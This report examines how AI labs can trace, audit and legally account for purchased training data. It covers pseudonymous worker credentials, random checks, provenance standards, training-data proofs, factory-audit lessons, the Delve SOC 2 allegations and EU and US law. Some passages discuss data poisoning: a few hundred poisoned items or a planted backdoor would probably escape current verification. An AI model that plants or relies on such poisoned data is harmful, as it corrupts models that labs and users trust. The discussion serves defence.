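### Keeping workers' names from the lab

A neutral organisation, here called an identity holder, could connect pseudonyms to real people in this way:

1. The worker shows the identity holder an identity document and any professional licence.
2. The holder checks them and gives her a pseudonym and a signed credential, such as "lawyer licensed in China, checked in May 2026".
3. She signs each batch with a key that belongs to the pseudonym.
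4. The lab checks the signature and the credential. If it has a question, the holder forwards it to her.
5. The holder reveals her name only in circumstances that she agreed to beforehand, such as a court order, and tells her when it does so.

A worker's pseudonym should stay the same across all the vendors that supply one lab. Otherwise, someone the lab had caught poisoning data could return through another vendor. The pseudonym should differ between labs, so that two labs cannot combine their files to piece together a worker's work history.

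The holder could also keep data subjects' consent forms. To test them, a lab would pick 50 at random, and the holder would phone the signers to ask what they thought they had agreed to.

If a vendor pays the holder a fee for each worker approved, the holder earns more by approving people carelessly. If the lab instead paid for each check, whatever the result, that incentive would disappear. Even a careful holder can't stop a worker from lending out her key, as some workers on Outlier lent out their accounts.

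### Registers, contracts and surprise checks

A register of subcontractors lists every company that may handle the data, with its owner, trading names, country and task, and the batches it received. It has to include subsidiaries, because a lab that dealt with Scale AI might not have recognised the name Remotasks. Software suppliers such as LiteLLM need a separate list because they don't sign for batches.

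The lab can reach most companies on the register only through a flow-down clause, a term that each vendor must pass on to its own subcontractors. Such a clause might require each company to keep batch records, let an inspector see them, and put the same clause in its next contract. The vendor will enforce the clause more carefully if the lab pays only for batches whose records go all the way back to a producer.

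The contract can also limit further subcontracting. A strict two-tier limit would have ruled out the campus agents in the Beijing order, but it might also rule out the local recruiter who knows where to find Swahili speakers. Requiring the lab's written approval for each new company is more flexible, and it lets the lab ask what that company adds for its share of the money.

Random checks work best if the vendor commits to its data before it learns what the lab will inspect. The vendor first sends the single code that represents the whole delivery. The lab then draws item numbers at random and asks for those items and their records. The vendor can't improve them at this point because the new versions wouldn't match the code. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order to test models, with a developer committing to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test questions.

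The lab should check the records as well as the answers. For example, it could go through the identity holder to send a producer one of her own legal answers and ask how she reached it. A lawyer should be able to explain the answer easily, while a student who pasted it would probably struggle.

Keeping each vendor's data in a separate store makes it easier to remove before training. Removing it afterwards is much harder. Suppose one vendor supplied 5% of a dataset and each training step uses 64 randomly chosen items. About 96% of the steps would include something from that vendor (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), so the lab couldn't fix the problem by undoing a few of them. It could save a copy of the model before introducing a new vendor's data and return to that copy if something went wrong, but it would lose all the later training. Labels on the data should name every company that held it, as well as the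 tier-one vendor, because the same subcontractor may work for several vendors.

### What existing standards cover

Several organisations have published standards that include parts of this system. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, worked with IBM and 18 other companies to develop provenance standards, which the standards body OASIS now manages. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft for public comment until June 12, 2026.

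*How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas these standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. Its author, Bobbit, is an engineer at Cisco and co-chairs the OASIS committee. Her list of required information also includes where companies process and store the data. The testers who didn't know their Roomba images were leaving the United States might have wanted that information.

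IBM found that it could approve datasets faster with the standards, but it gave no figures, and it had changed its technology and procedures at the same time. It also noted that public provenance information may be wrong or missing, so employees have to find out the details themselves. A common form only makes such gaps easier to notice.

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches signed information called Content Credentials to individual media files. The credentials can show that a particular camera took a picture and that a particular program edited it. They would suit purchased photographs and video, although software that strips a file's metadata may remove them too.

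SPDX is a format for a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Software companies use such lists to find which of their programs contain a faulty library. SPDX 3.0 added sections for AI models and datasets, and it can record that a model was trained on a given dataset. Hong and colleagues observe that the AI bill of materials follows direct dependencies. In a vendor chain, a lab would itself have to add each earlier source and hand-off.

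| Scheme | Main contents | What a lab would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, history, rights, intended use and restrictions | Each producer's pseudonym and qualification; signatures at hand-offs |
| C2PA | The origin and edits of a media file, with signatures | Consent of the people shown; links to training runs |
| SPDX 3.0 | A dataset's collection method, preparation, licence and known biases; which models trained on it | Individual producers; consent forms; each company in the chain |
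| NSA guidance | Hashes, signatures, an append-only log and supplier certificates | Producers' qualifications; what data subjects agreed to |

A lab could use the OASIS fields to describe a batch, C2PA for recordings, SPDX to connect batches to models, and the NSA's advice on signing and storage. But it should require more from supplier certificates than the NSA does. The NSA suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no "known compromised data", which a vendor could truthfully do without ever having looked for any.

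### Proving which data a model used

The lab still reports the list of batches in a training run itself, so a regulator might suspect that it left some out. A hash of the finished model wouldn't rule this out, because it doesn't show how the model was trained.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for an outside verifier to check. The lab hands over its data, its code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that it saved during training. The check has three parts:

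1. The lab must hash every training item and combine the codes into a number called a seed. The seed determines the model's random starting values and the order of the data. Changing any item would change the whole order, so the lab can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The verifier looks for signs of recent memory. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. If the lab claims that a set of documents came just before the fifth checkpoint, the effect should be strongest there.
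3. The verifier repeats suspicious stretches of training and checks whether the result comes close to the lab's next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small variations.

The first two parts add about 1.3% to the computation for a training run if the verifier samples 1% of the data. Repeating training takes more computation. The main experiment used a small GPT-2 model and saved 18 checkpoints, so repeating one of the 18 stretches would take about 5.6% of the original computation.

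Choi and colleagues then tried to cheat their own system. The memory test caught invented checkpoints, but it missed data the lab hadn't declared, because the verifier didn't know what to test for. But adding 5% of undeclared computer code to one stretch of training left an unusually large change in the model, which retraining confirmed. A modest addition in only a few stretches could still escape detection. The method can't yet detect small insertions such as a backdoor, so a few hundred poisoned documents would probably go unnoticed.

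The method also fails for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data as it trains. A lab could hash a practice environment it bought, but wouldn't know beforehand what the model would do there. Data delivered during training is less of a problem, because the lab can calculate a new seed for each large delivery.

Many labs would refuse to show a verifier all their data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to fine-tuning. The lab builds a hash tree in which each entry covers one example with its source, licence and preparation. A notary can record the hash at the top of the tree before training begins. For every training step, the lab then proves that it chose its examples from the tree and updated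 the model correctly.

They report that proving a step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, while checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. At 64 examples per step, one pass through an order of 100,000 examples would need 1,563 steps, and proving them one after another would take about 7 to 14 hours.

These figures may be optimistic for a commercial model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the fine-tuning paper doesn't give the size of its model. It cites two to four minutes per step for another system, tested on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which is about a thousand times as long as the training takes. At that rate, 1,563 steps would take roughly two to four and a half days. Both systems save work by training only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the rest of the model fixed, and neither proves what data the original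 model learned from.

Methods that need less computation require more trust or prove less. Special hardware can certify which program it ran, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several companies can repeat the same training, which works if at least one of them is honest. Liang and colleagues' system took 131 seconds to prove the main calculations for a test of a 13-billion-parameter model. That test shows how well the finished model performs on an auditor's questions, but not which data it was trained on.

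A lab that has dropped a vendor may want to prove that its new model was never trained on that vendor's data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem. The zero-knowledge method is a partial solution, because every fine-tuning example must come from the declared tree. However, someone could have put the vendor's work into the tree under another name.

Most labs need batch records more urgently than proofs of training. The Beijing lab's problem began long before training, so even a flawless proof would have shown only that its model learned from 95,000 padded answers.

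### The order for 100,000 items

If the Beijing lab had used all these controls, its tier-one vendor would first have had to register the provincial subcontractor and ask for approval. An honest application would have shown the lab two layers of middlemen before anyone wrote an answer, and the lab would probably have ended the arrangement.

A dishonest vendor could leave the subcontractor off the register and sign for the work itself. It would still need producers with credentials in law, medicine or programming, which the students couldn't get. If it paid 20 qualified people to put their pseudonyms on all the answers, each would appear to have written 5,000. At ten minutes an answer, that is 833 hours each, or nearly 21 full-time weeks, so the dates in the records would be implausible if the order took a month.

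| Failure | Relevant control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subcontractors | Register and signed hand-offs | Caught, unless the vendor signs for everyone |
| Students presented as experts | Credentials and questions to producers | Caught, unless experts lend their names convincingly |
| 95,000 padded items | Random checks after the vendor commits | Caught almost at once by a competent reader |
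| Undeclared chatbot use | Tool field and questions to producers | Partly caught; a false entry helps the lab reclaim its money |
| A patient's question copied from a forum | Consent or licence reference | Usually missed if the student hides the source |
| 250 poisoned items | Random checks and pseudonyms | Often missed, but easier to remove once the lab finds one |
| The same answers sold to another lab | Hashes | Missed unless the labs compare codes and the copies are identical |

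The controls would therefore have stopped the fraud that Z Finance describes, mostly through ordinary checks on people and companies. They would do much less against a qualified worker who secretly used a chatbot or planted a few hundred bad answers.

### False statements with valid signatures

A signature shows that the holder of a key made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement was true. If a recruiter forges the neighbour's consent and signs the record, every later company can verify the recruiter's signature and still pass the forged consent on to the lab. The NSA guidance quotes a similar warning that Content Credentials cannot by themselves establish whether content is "true".

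False entries are most likely where the data begins, because the lab knows least about that stage and the people involved in it earn least. More cryptography further along the chain won't help, so the lab needs evidence from someone other than the person making the statement, such as a phone call to a neighbour or a licence number that a medical board can confirm.

Signed records still make lying riskier. The log shows when a company entered each statement, so a vendor can't add consent forms after a journalist calls and claim they were there all along. The signature also makes the record an attestation, a statement for which a named party has taken responsibility. If it proves false, the lab knows whom to confront, and the recruiter can't claim that someone altered her words.

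### Cost, surveillance and stored identities

Keeping these records would have been cheap for the Beijing order. If 500 producers each needed a 100-yuan identity check, the lab would spend 50,000 yuan, or 1% of its budget. Paying a lawyer 500 yuan an hour to spend six minutes on each of 300 random items would add 15,000 yuan. Honest work would have cost far more, since 100,000 answers at ten minutes each and the same hourly rate come to about 8.3 million yuan, well over the lab's budget of 5 million.

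Consent and records add proportionally more to the cost of cheap data. Laotai pays small-town shops about 30 to 35 yuan for an hour of video, so spending another 5 yuan on consent and records would raise that cost by around 15%. A rival who skipped both could undercut him, unless buyers refused video that came without records.

The same records could be used to watch workers. To prove that nobody has borrowed an account, a platform might film workers at their desks or log every keystroke. Sama's annotators already worked under a system that tracked their bathroom breaks. A list of who opened which file would have helped Sama look for the people who spoke to the Swedish newspapers.

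A lab can reduce this risk by collecting less. The minimal record needs only a city and a day, not a street address or a minute-by-minute timeline. This makes some fraud harder to spot, but a few unannounced video calls could check whether the right person is working, without the need for constant monitoring. Workers should be able to read and correct their own records, and the contract should forbid vendors from using the records to set pay or find whistleblowers.

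A thief who broke into the identity holder's systems could also learn the names behind thousands of pseudonyms. The Mercor hackers claimed to have taken identity documents. To reduce this risk, a holder could delete its copies of such documents after checking them and encrypt the list of names so that opening it requires keys from two separate organisations.

A single holder could also exclude someone from the whole industry by withdrawing her credential, perhaps because of one vendor's unfair complaint. She would need a way to appeal to someone who doesn't depend on that vendor for business. Several holders would spread the risk of theft and let her apply to another one, but the same person could then register twice. The holders could look for duplicates by comparing hashes of passport numbers. They would have to mix a secret key into the calculation, because passport numbers are short enough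 for a thief to hash every possible one and find the matches.

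## Audits and legal duties

Signed records can be false, so auditors from outside the vendor chain have to compare them with what happened. The auditors can examine only what a contract or law lets them see.

### What counts as an audit

In an audit, an independent party tests a company's claims against evidence, using a stated standard. If a vendor claims that licensed doctors wrote its medical answers, the auditor first decides what would prove it, such as an entry in a medical register, then looks for that proof for a sample of the answers.

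In a self-assessment, a vendor fills in its own checklist. This can reveal honest mistakes, but the vendor chooses the evidence and may lose a customer by reporting a failure. Certification is a formal statement that a company meets a standard. It often follows an audit and stays valid for a year or more, so it may not cover subcontractors the vendor has hired since it was issued.

Journalists are independent too, and they uncovered many of the known problems with purchased training data. But a reporter can't demand a vendor's bank statements, and usually starts where something already seems wrong. The Swedish newspapers, for example, could not measure how much of the footage from Meta's glasses was intimate, which an auditor could estimate from a random sample.

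### What an auditor needs to see

| Question | Records | Test | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the data? | Contracts at every tier, payment records, batch records | Compare payments to workers with the work delivered | Ask workers what they made, how, and under whose account |
| Whose data is it, and what did they agree to? | Every version of the consent form, instructions to recruiters | Search raw samples for people who never signed | Ask signers what they thought they had agreed to |
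| Which client and use does it serve? | Orders, resale agreements, project descriptions that workers saw | Compare the promised use with the lab's training records | Ask workers and project managers what the vendor told them |

Payment records are especially useful because a bank holds another copy. In the Beijing order for 100,000 questions and answers, an auditor looking for payments to doctors and lawyers would have found about 3 million yuan going to another company. She would then need that company's books. If her contract gave her no right to see them, she should report that she could not trace 60% of the money, rather than report that she found no problem.

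She can also compare payments with output. If a vendor delivers 10,000 hours of annotation in a month but pays only 20 people, each would have to work 500 hours, or more than 16 hours a day, so other people probably did some of the work.

An auditor needs raw samples because editing can remove evidence. A vendor that cuts a neighbour's voice from a Swahili recording protects her privacy, but the edited recording no longer shows that she was in the room. The auditor could listen to a few originals on the vendor's premises without taking copies.

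An auditor should choose interviewees from the payment records, since a vendor will tend to suggest satisfied workers. Managers shouldn't attend the interviews or know whom the auditor picked. Suppose 10% of the workers use borrowed accounts and half of those would admit it in private. Ten random interviews would have a 40% chance of finding at least one worker who admits it, and 30 would have a 79% chance. More interviews won't help if a manager sits in and nobody dares to admit anything.

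An audit of the vendor alone can't establish how a lab used the data. The vendor can show what it told workers, but only the lab knows which models it trained on the data.

### Lessons from clothing factories

Clothing brands had been inspecting their suppliers' factories for about two decades when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Less than a year earlier, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom Apparels, a garment factory in the building. TÜV Rheinland later argued that its auditors had gone to check working conditions, not the building's structure. That may be true, but a buyer who knew only that the factory had been audited could easily have assumed it was safe.

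Two fires in 2012 exposed other weaknesses. More than 250 people died at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, a few weeks after it received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions. The Italian company that issued the certificate had subcontracted the inspection to a local firm. At Tazreen Fashions near Dhaka, a fire killed at least 112 people. Walmart no longer allowed the factory to make its clothes, but it said a supplier had moved an order there without permission.

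Factory managers often knew when auditors were coming, so they cleaned up and told workers what to say. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, reported this in *Looking for a Quick Fix* (2005), which drew on interviews with 670 workers at 40 factories in eight countries. The campaign may have interviewed a higher share of dissatisfied workers than a random sample would include.

Stronger evidence comes from *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), in which Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits from 2004 to 2009. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before, if they had less training, or if the supplier paid for the audit. An audit's result therefore depended on the auditor as well as on conditions in the factory.

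These lessons apply to data vendors with some changes. A surprise visit reveals little when annotators work from home, but an auditor can ask to see the task queue immediately or call a worker who is logged in. Annotation software can also record who labelled an image and when, which gives the auditor information that a factory inspector can't get from a finished shirt.

### Fairwork and the buyers' own rules

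Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Berlin research centre WZB, comes closest to auditing how data vendors treat workers. It scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In each category, the first point is for meeting a basic standard and the second is for meeting a higher one. Researchers award a point only if they find enough evidence that the company meets the standard, so a zero can reflect either bad conditions or a lack of evidence.

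An earlier round of scores covered 15 platforms, including Scale AI, Appen and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Outsource Accelerator reports that none met basic standards of fair work. The highest score was five, and four platforms scored zero. In a survey, 752 workers in 94 countries spent about 27% of their time on unpaid activities, such as looking for tasks and taking tests. A worker who earned $5 per paid hour would therefore average about $3.65 per hour overall.

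In its latest ratings, Fairwork (2025) assessed 16 online platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Scale AI's Remotasks. It has also reported separately on the work of two outsourcing firms, Appen in the Philippines and Sama in Kenya and Uganda. Both reports list changes the companies made, which suggests that an assessment can lead to improvements. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) of Tinkogroup, an Estonian vendor whose workers are mostly in Ukraine, combined desk research with evidence from management and other sources.

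Fairwork's main advantage over a document review is its contact with workers. But it assesses jobs rather than datasets, so a vendor could pay its annotators well and earn a high score without knowing whether the people in its recordings consented to anything.

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. Its 2022 *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* ask labs that buy data work to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and keep a channel open for their questions. A pilot could have shown the Beijing lab that its price was too low for qualified work. But the guidelines are voluntary and don't provide for an outside auditor.

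Google's and Microsoft's supplier codes of conduct set standards for how suppliers treat workers. Microsoft also requires suppliers that handle personal data to confirm every year that they meet its data protection rules. It asks some higher-risk suppliers for an independent assessment, while others assess themselves. Suppliers must also tell Microsoft which subcontractors will handle the data, so if they report honestly, Microsoft can identify companies beyond its direct suppliers.

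Reports about Google's suppliers suggest that a code doesn't guarantee good conditions. According to SOMO, Equal Times reported in 2025 that workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum wage. Other media reported that GlobalLogic dismissed workers improving Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions. After such dismissals, an auditor would have trouble getting frank answers from the remaining workers. These reports don't prove that Google ignored its code.

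### The allegations against Delve

Many buyers also ask for security certificates. The most common American one is a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm assesses how a company protects customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's safeguards at one moment, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. A data vendor with a good SOC 2 report may store its recordings safely, but the assessment doesn't cover whether the recordings are what the vendor claims.

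In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for such audits, of faking them. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that hundreds of the company's customers wrongly believed they met the standards. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations included that audit conclusions existed before the observation period ended. Reports also allegedly marked safeguards as effective when evidence of testing was missing.

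In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing or faking reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the safeguards and write the final opinions, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that its ready-made board minutes are only templates. But it also said that its platform gives customers a draft report before the auditors test anything, and that many auditors come from Delve's network. An auditor who depends on Delve for referrals has a reason to accept the draft.

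Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers. He wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed auditors that did not meet its standards, stopped automation that affected audits and offered free repeat audits. Kaushik still called many of the claims fabricated or taken out of context, and said an attacker had become a customer under false pretences to steal data. Even if the documents were stolen this way, they could still be genuine.

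LiteLLM, the software library involved in the Mercor breach, connects the dispute to the vendor chain. In April 2026, two plaintiffs sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve in a Texas federal court. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that the plaintiffs accuse Delve of fabricating at least 494 reports and say LiteLLM obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 security certificates through Delve. Mercor was not Delve's customer. A lab that relied on these certificates would have trusted Mercor to choose safe software, LiteLLM to choose a reliable compliance firm, and that firm's auditors to do their job.

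The plaintiffs have proved none of this, and the breach is weak evidence that the certificates were false. A company could pass an honest SOC 2 audit and later use a compromised tool, as LiteLLM's team believes it did. After the accusations, LiteLLM switched to another compliance company, Vanta, and *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced a new report. The plaintiffs treat the switch as an implicit admission, but LiteLLM would have had reason to leave Delve even if the old certificates were sound.

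Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, blames the industry for turning SOC 2 reports into a box-ticking exercise. A lab can protect itself by reading the full report and checking which period it covers and whether the auditor is licensed. ComplianceHub.Wiki also recommends being suspicious of a company that obtained several certificates in less than 60 days for under $15,000.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

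*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy for this conflict of interest. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

In one experiment, researchers changed the audit rules for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

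Labs could adopt a similar arrangement for their vendors by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors at random and has a second auditor repeat about one audit in ten. A vendor with several customers would then need only one audit. The comparison is imperfect because a technician can measure smoke again, but an auditor may be unable to reconstruct a conversation about consent from three years ago. It works better for payments, dates and workers' identities, which leave records.

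### What the law requires

A lab can negotiate for an audit, but a small buyer may lack the bargaining power, and a large one may prefer not to know what an audit would find. Several laws require some disclosure or checking even without a negotiated audit. The table shows the status of these laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | Does it reach below the tier-one vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025 | No |
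| EU AI Act, data governance | For high-risk systems, with revised deadlines | Indirectly, through the origin of the data |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Yes, when vendors handle personal data for the lab |
| EU due diligence law | Companies must comply from July 2029 | Yes, where serious harm is likely |
| California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| US bulk data rule | In force since April 2025 | Partly, when data goes abroad |
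| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably not |

#### European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data in the public summaries that the AI Act requires, and neither named a supplier. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

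Developers of most general-purpose models must also keep a more detailed file for the Commission's AI Office. It must cover where the training data came from and how the developer obtained and selected it. An official could use the file to ask about subcontractors, but the Act doesn't set the number of tiers the developer must trace.

Stricter rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their makers must manage how they collect and label data, and must know where it came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. The maker of a hiring tool would find this hard without information from the lower tiers. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026) notes revised deadlines. The Commission had proposed delays to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring,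 and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety rules.

The GDPR, Europe's general data protection law, goes further on paper. If a lab hires a vendor to handle personal data on its behalf, the vendor needs the lab's written permission to use a subcontractor and must impose the same data protection duties on it. The vendor remains liable to the lab if the subcontractor fails, and must allow audits. These rules apply differently to a company such as Laotai's, because a trader who collects recordings to sell to anyone decides for himself how to use them. He would have to justify the collection and directly inform the people recorded.

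The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations and supply chains. The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026, and it now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. Google and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, while coverage of a smaller lab would depend on its European sales.

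Companies covered by the law have to examine indirect suppliers as well as direct ones, starting where abuses are most likely and most severe. The law covers suppliers who help develop a product, which probably includes data workers, and it protects rights including fair wages and privacy. However, the 2026 changes limit the information a large company may demand from smaller partners, and remove the EU-wide rules on when victims can sue. An AI lab might therefore ask a recruiter in Dar es Salaam few questions, even though its duty to examine suppliers extends to her.

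#### United States

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary must describe the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the developer bought or licensed any data, whether the datasets contain personal information, and when the data was collected. A lab could comply by describing what it bought without identifying who recorded or wrote it. The law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general ban on unfair business practices.

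The Department of Justice's rule on bulk sensitive data is meant to keep Americans' personal data away from hostile governments. As issued, it names six countries of concern, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It bans sales to buyers linked to those countries when the data covers more than a set number of Americans, such as 1,000 for facial images. The ban applies even if names have been removed from the data.

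A company may hire a vendor or worker in one of those countries only if it takes security measures, and since October 2025 it has also needed an independent audit every year. A vendor that wanted gig workers in Venezuela to label the faces of 2,000 Americans today would have to follow these rules. iRobot's test images went to Venezuelan workers in 2020, before the rules existed.

An American who sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must also make the buyer promise not to resell it to a country of concern. This requirement covers resale, but the rule doesn't address whether the people who produced the data consented. It also wouldn't stop Mercor from selling Alibaba a programming environment that contained no sensitive data about Americans.

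Illinois's SB 315 will be the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law resembles California's SB 53, under which large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Auditors would probably examine data vendors only if a developer's framework made promises about them, such as a commitment to trace any data that might carry a backdoor.

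### The complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb asked European regulators to investigate how Scale AI monitors workers on its Outlier platform. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the group announced two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group said Outlier has more than 900,000 workers.

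*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) divides the accusations into three groups. Outlier allegedly put tracking software on workers' devices, made them undergo repeated face checks through the verification company Persona, and did not answer their requests for their own data. Each complaint concerns an individual worker, and no regulator has reached a decision.

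EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch worker's computer connected to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and other companies on May 22. The French complaint describes a tool called Fullstory that logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that researchers could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session.

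Scale AI told Reuters the next day that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its data practices and requires consent. It also said it uses tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. According to the company, some projects use a separate tool, which contributors switch on themselves, to record time and screen activity.

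Some of this monitoring has an obvious use in detecting fraud. AlgorithmWatch found people trading Outlier accounts, and typing data can show that someone pasted in a finished answer. It is less clear why LinkedIn would need data from a page where someone is working. The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given. If workers must accept the trackers to earn money, regulators may decide that they had no real choice, although Scale AI could defend some checks as necessary to prevent fraud.

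Monitoring can also collect data about people who have nothing to do with the job. The Texas plaintiffs allege that Mercor required contractors to use software that took random screenshots of their screens, capturing private emails and other companies' trade secrets. They also allege that Mercor supplied such material to unnamed developers to train language models. If they are right, monitoring meant to check who did the work also produced training data without consent.

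The complaints name Scale AI but none of the labs that buy its data. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator leads the case, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions. The workers may also wait a long time. Of the 890 cases noyb listed on its website in late October, 408 (46%) were still pending.

### What auditors could see in private

xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A complete public list of suppliers, orders and prices would give rivals more than AB 2013 does, and a list of workers would endanger their privacy.

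An auditor can examine such records without publishing them. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho argue for a system of outside AI audits, with an oversight body to accredit the auditors. An accredited auditor of training data could see the lab's orders, follow a random sample of the data through every tier of vendors, and interview workers under their pseudonyms. The auditor could read the most sensitive records on the company's computers and take away only notes.

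The EU already divides information this way for very large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, these companies pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. They may remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators receive the full text and an explanation of what is missing. The auditor can't have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, and can't charge a fee that depends on the result.

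Giving auditors private access has drawbacks. An auditor who works for several labs would hold secrets from all of them, and might be easier for criminals to steal from than any one lab. A lab could also use a confidential audit to reassure the public without revealing what the auditor found. In Bovens's terms, the public could not question the lab about its conduct.

Publishing a few figures would reduce the second problem without telling rivals much about a client's next model. Suppose an auditor picked 400 batches at random and traced 340 to identified producers, but found valid consent for only 290. The lab could publish those numbers along with the auditor's name, the standard used, who paid and how many companies refused access. A regulator could then ask what happened to the other 110 batches and whether the lab had trained on them.
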